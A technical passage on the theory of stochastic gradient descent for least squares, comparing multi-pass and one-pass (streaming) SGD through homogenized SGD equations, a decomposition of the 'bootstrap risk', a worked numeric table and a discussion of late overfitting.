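In least squares, the bootstrap error has an exact formula. Paquette and colleagues start from one-pass SGD with batches of one and let τ count steps rather than epochs. When new data come from the training distribution, the matching form of HSGD is

dw = −γ ∇R(w) dτ + γ √(2R(w) H) dW

The population risk R replaces the average training loss, and the covariance H of new inputs replaces G/n. The two Volterra equations of the multi-pass case become one, because training and population risk are now the same quantity:

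Ωˢ(τ) = R(vˢ(γτ)) + γ² ∫₀^τ tr[H² e^(−2γH(τ−σ))] Ωˢ(σ) dσ

where vˢ is gradient flow on the population risk.

Over any fixed number of steps, multi-pass HSGD converges to this streaming version as n grows, because the training loss and the sample covariance approach their population values. The theorem does not cover step counts that grow with n. Paquette and colleagues expect the match to fail at about n steps, because multi-pass SGD has by then repeated some examples and missed others.

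Collins-Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, proved that one-pass SGD follows this equation, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d when the number of steps is proportional to the dimension d. They assume that the labels come from a linear model with light-tailed noise and that the inputs' squared lengths vary little in high dimensions. Multi-pass SGD is one-pass SGD on a distribution that consists only of the n training examples. This distribution is far from meeting the conditions on the inputs, so the multi-pass case needs a separate proof.

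In a simulation with d = 2,000, multi-pass SGD did much better than one pass over the same data when there were few examples. With many examples, one pass did slightly better.

### Splitting the bootstrap risk

Paquette and colleagues call the gap in population risk between multi-pass and streaming SGD after τ steps the bootstrap risk. Subtracting the two equations splits it into two parts:

Ω(τ/n) − Ωˢ(τ) = [R(v(γτ/n)) − R(vˢ(γτ))] + [multi-pass noise penalty − streaming noise penalty]

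The model part compares gradient flow on the training loss with gradient flow on the population risk, so it measures the effect of having only n examples. The noise part is the difference between two noise penalties and can be positive or negative. For least squares, the equations also give the time when the two risks begin to separate, which corresponds to the stopping time in Nakkiran and colleagues' claim.

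After long training at a constant learning rate, the bootstrap risk tends to

R(v(∞)) − R* + (γΨ∞/2n) tr[HG(G + δI)⁻¹] − γ tr(H) R*/(2 − γ tr(H))

where R* is the lowest possible risk. The limit that Paquette and colleagues print leaves out the last term, the streaming noise penalty, although their general theorem for constant learning rates implies it. The term is zero only if a linear model can predict new data perfectly.

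It can change the conclusion. The table applies the full formula to the earlier Gaussian example, where R* = 0.5, tr(H) = 1 and there is no ridge penalty.

| Examples per parameter | γ | Model part | Noise penalty, reused data | Noise penalty, fresh data | Bootstrap risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | −0.25 |
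| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Noise raises the risk more on fresh data in every row at the same learning rate. Fitting the training set shrinks the residuals that create the noise, whereas the residuals on fresh examples never fall below the label noise. At γ = 1.5 the difference is large enough that SGD on two examples per parameter ends with a lower risk than SGD with unlimited fresh data. SGD still has a higher risk than the matching gradient flow in every row except the last, where the multi-pass penalty is zero. A learning rate that decays slowly to zero removes both penalties and leaves only the model part.

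### Why late overfitting needs reused data

Gradient flow on the population risk can never increase that risk, because it always moves downhill, but gradient flow on the training loss can increase it by fitting label noise. Late overfitting therefore comes from the model part of the bootstrap risk. In simulations by Paquette and colleagues with 2,000 Gaussian features, the population risk of multi-pass SGD fell and then rose, while that of streaming SGD did not rise again.

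*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds the same difference in networks with several weight matrices. Under full-batch training, the error on an example depends on all the earlier steps that used it. This dependence accumulates and causes the gap between training and test loss. A fresh batch at every step removes the dependence, so the sampling noise is independent across steps and only adds variance, by an amount that shrinks as the batch grows.

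Collins–Woodfin and Paquette remark that more data can only improve one-pass SGD. An exception occurs at a constant learning rate when training starts close to the best solution. In the Gaussian example with γ = 1, the risk rises from 0.6 to 1.0 because the noise keeps SGD away from the minimum. This is not overfitting, since no example is reused, and a learning rate below one third prevents the increase.
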